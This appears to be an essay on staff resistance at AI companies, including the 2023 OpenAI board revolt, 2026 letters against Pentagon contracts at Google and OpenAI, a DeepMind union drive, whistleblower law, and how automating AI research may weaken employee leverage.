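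In May 2024 two hundred DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. One employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more". Google was already selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces through its cloud business.

### OpenAI in November 2023

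The most successful staff revolt at an AI company was over the dismissal of its chief executive, not over weapons. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left.

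The OpenAI employees' threat to resign was unusually believable. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised a job to everyone who wanted one and offered to match their pay. It also had the computers they would need and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The employees who signed could have left with little interruption to their pay, leaving the board with almost no staff.

One explanation is loyalty to Altman, who had hired many of the signers. Another is money, since OpenAI was arranging for investors to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cancelled the sale. The signers themselves appealed to the mission, writing that the board lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, later said that some staff feared he would retaliate if they did not support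 him.

It is unclear from the letter which motive mattered most, because signing served all of them. Signing also became safer with every new name, and nobody had to carry out the threat. Ilya Sutskever had voted as a director to dismiss Altman three days before he signed, so at least one signature reflected alarm at what was happening to the company.

The revolt shows that AI staff can overrule the legal owner of their work within days if nearly all of them act together and have jobs available elsewhere. But they used that power to restore their boss, defeating the only body that could dismiss him. A board that wanted to keep a dangerous model from its own chief executive could meet the same resistance.

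### Letters between rival companies

On 27 February 2026, the day of the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, two coalitions of technology workers asked their employers to refuse unrestricted military use of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). One coalition was made up of unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The other was made up of workers at Google and OpenAI who signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided".

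The signers at Google and OpenAI accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that another would give in. They wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*). At first, The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900 in all, according to Fortune (2026).

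The staff had described the companies' problem well, but they could not commit their companies to anything. OpenAI still made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. Staff protested and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The protests probably improved the contract's wording, but the Pentagon still got the models. It is hard to tell how much of the pressure came from staff and how much from customers.

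In July 2026, workers in the industry also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title, and Anthropic delayed a training run that autumn. The letter may have influenced him, but he had several other reasons to slow down.

### Google's classified contract

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). The signers worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but they asked for a broader ban because Google would not be able to see how the military used its models on a classified network. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* quotes their warning that harmful uses might happen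 "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

Google signed anyway, agreeing to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose. Fortune's reporter Beatrice Nolan wrote that the agreement states the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told her that Google must remove technical safeguards that get in the government's way. He thought OpenAI had obtained a firmer promise about surveillance, though OpenAI has published less of its contract.

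About a thousand people eventually signed the April letter, roughly 0.5 per cent of Alphabet's staff and a tenth of the share that had signed in 2018. Some employees had never heard of the letter, because Google did not announce the contract internally. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said organising became harder after 2018 because the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

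Google also had more to lose by agreeing with its staff in 2026 than in 2018, when it gave up a small contract. It had far more government business to protect, and the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal would not have kept AI out of classified networks.

### Ten engineers or one

Turner had expected a petition to fail. He reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, because a few hard-to-replace people lead the important AI teams. He first thought he might need ten of these leaders, then decided one might be enough. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, co-led the Gemini project and had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

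Turner also worried that a larger group would be easy to break up. Pichai could offer the most senior members $15 million each to stay, and once a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving would achieve anything. Buying off all ten would cost $150 million, less than Meta agreed to pay one researcher in 2025.

So Turner tried to strengthen Dean's position. He got about 250 colleagues to sign a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal, and several senior employees signalled that they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai. Turner also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal. Under it, Dean would appoint a seven-member body to review military contracts, and the company would have to tell its AI staff each year about any cases in which it had overruled that body.

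In March Dean and other AI researchers from Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Over lunch a week later, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to two policy officials. They never answered Turner, and Google signed the contract in April.

Dean left Google in August, though there is no public evidence that he left because of the contract. Turner infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign, and believes that such a threat could have stopped the deal, though nobody can test that now. Even if Turner is right, the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, as he acknowledges, and used xAI's models instead.

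The staff may still have delayed Google's deal. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report from March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven in 2018. The court brief added to their worry that Google might back out again. Distrust of Google's employees may partly explain why OpenAI reached its agreement two months before Google did. The Maven protesters therefore influenced the Pentagon's choice of supplier eight years later, though the Pentagon had other suppliers in the meantime.

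### A union at DeepMind

DeepMind's British staff then sought a permanent say. In May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind supported asking Google to recognise two unions. They wanted Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries and restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for independent ethical oversight and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google replied that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

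Talks with the company failed, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing Wired, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected a vote soon and gave the number as 1,200.

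Recognising the union would oblige Google to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over who buys Gemini. British law protects strikes mainly when they concern working conditions, so a strike against a Pentagon contract might be unlawful. The most useful demand may be the right to refuse projects, because it turns a political objection into a question about what an employee has to do at work.

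Some staff acted before the ballot. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who used AI to route electricity more efficiently, stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She later said that the staff should have gone on strike, HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

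Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at DeepMind, had resigned earlier that month because he thought Google's oversight of military AI was inadequate. The departures seem unlikely to stop the work. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces a BBC interview in which a current employee said that many motivated colleagues could leave, but that people early in their careers could replace them.

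### What whistleblower law protects

Liguori told the BBC that her contract bars her for life from criticising Google. British law cancels any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a danger to someone's safety. But a worker who goes to the press has to meet stricter conditions, and simply disagreeing with a lawful contract would probably not count as a protected disclosure.

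American law has similar limits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to their managers. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The act covers only staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer working on electricity grids would not qualify. It also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so it does not cover most objections to military use.

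Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report illegal conduct, or a serious danger to public safety, connected with a contract. The protection covers reports to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials, but not to a newspaper, and someone who gave a reporter classified details could go to prison. Federal law also protects staff of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Google's employees have had this protection for years, and Anthropic's gained it when the company went public.

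Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect AI workers nationwide if they reported security flaws or threats to public safety, even when nobody had broken a law. The bill would help someone who knew that a company was hiding a dangerous model, but it would do less for the people who objected to Google's contract, because most of them had nothing secret to report.

None of these laws gives an employee a general right to refuse lawful work. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. American labour law protects workers who act together over their own pay and conditions, but its protection is much less clear when they protest about a customer.

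### If AI does the research

Kirsch argued in June 2026 that a company that needs few staff will have nobody left to object. This applies to any employer, but AI companies may be among the first to test it because they are trying to automate their own research.

Technology workers have already lost some bargaining power. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that companies laid off nearly 400,000 of them between the start of 2025 and June 2026. Several companies gave AI as the reason, though companies also cut staff for unrelated reasons. Laura Nolan thinks employers want to move money into AI and believe that it may replace engineers. That belief weakens staff even if it is wrong, because an employer who expects to need fewer engineers next year has less reason to placate them now.

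Leading AI researchers are in a different position, because automation may make those who remain more valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2026 that people still direct their research, although models are doing a growing share of it. While that lasts, each remaining researcher supervises work that used to need a whole team. Ten such people could agree on a common position in one conversation, which a thousand engineers cannot do.

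A small group of researchers would also be much cheaper to buy off. Keeping ten researchers at Turner's figure of $15 million each would cost an employer $150 million, while keeping a thousand would cost $15 billion. A small group is also less likely to include someone who would refuse any price. If one researcher in a hundred would resign on principle, a staff of a thousand would include about ten of them, but a staff of ten would have about a 90% chance of including none.

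If AI eventually directs the research as well, even those ten people will lose their bargaining power. A company could then train its models to refuse what its staff used to refuse, but managers would decide which refusals to include and could remove them later. Under the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic, training a model to decline certain tasks could be a ground for blacklisting the supplier, which gives managers a reason to leave such refusals out.
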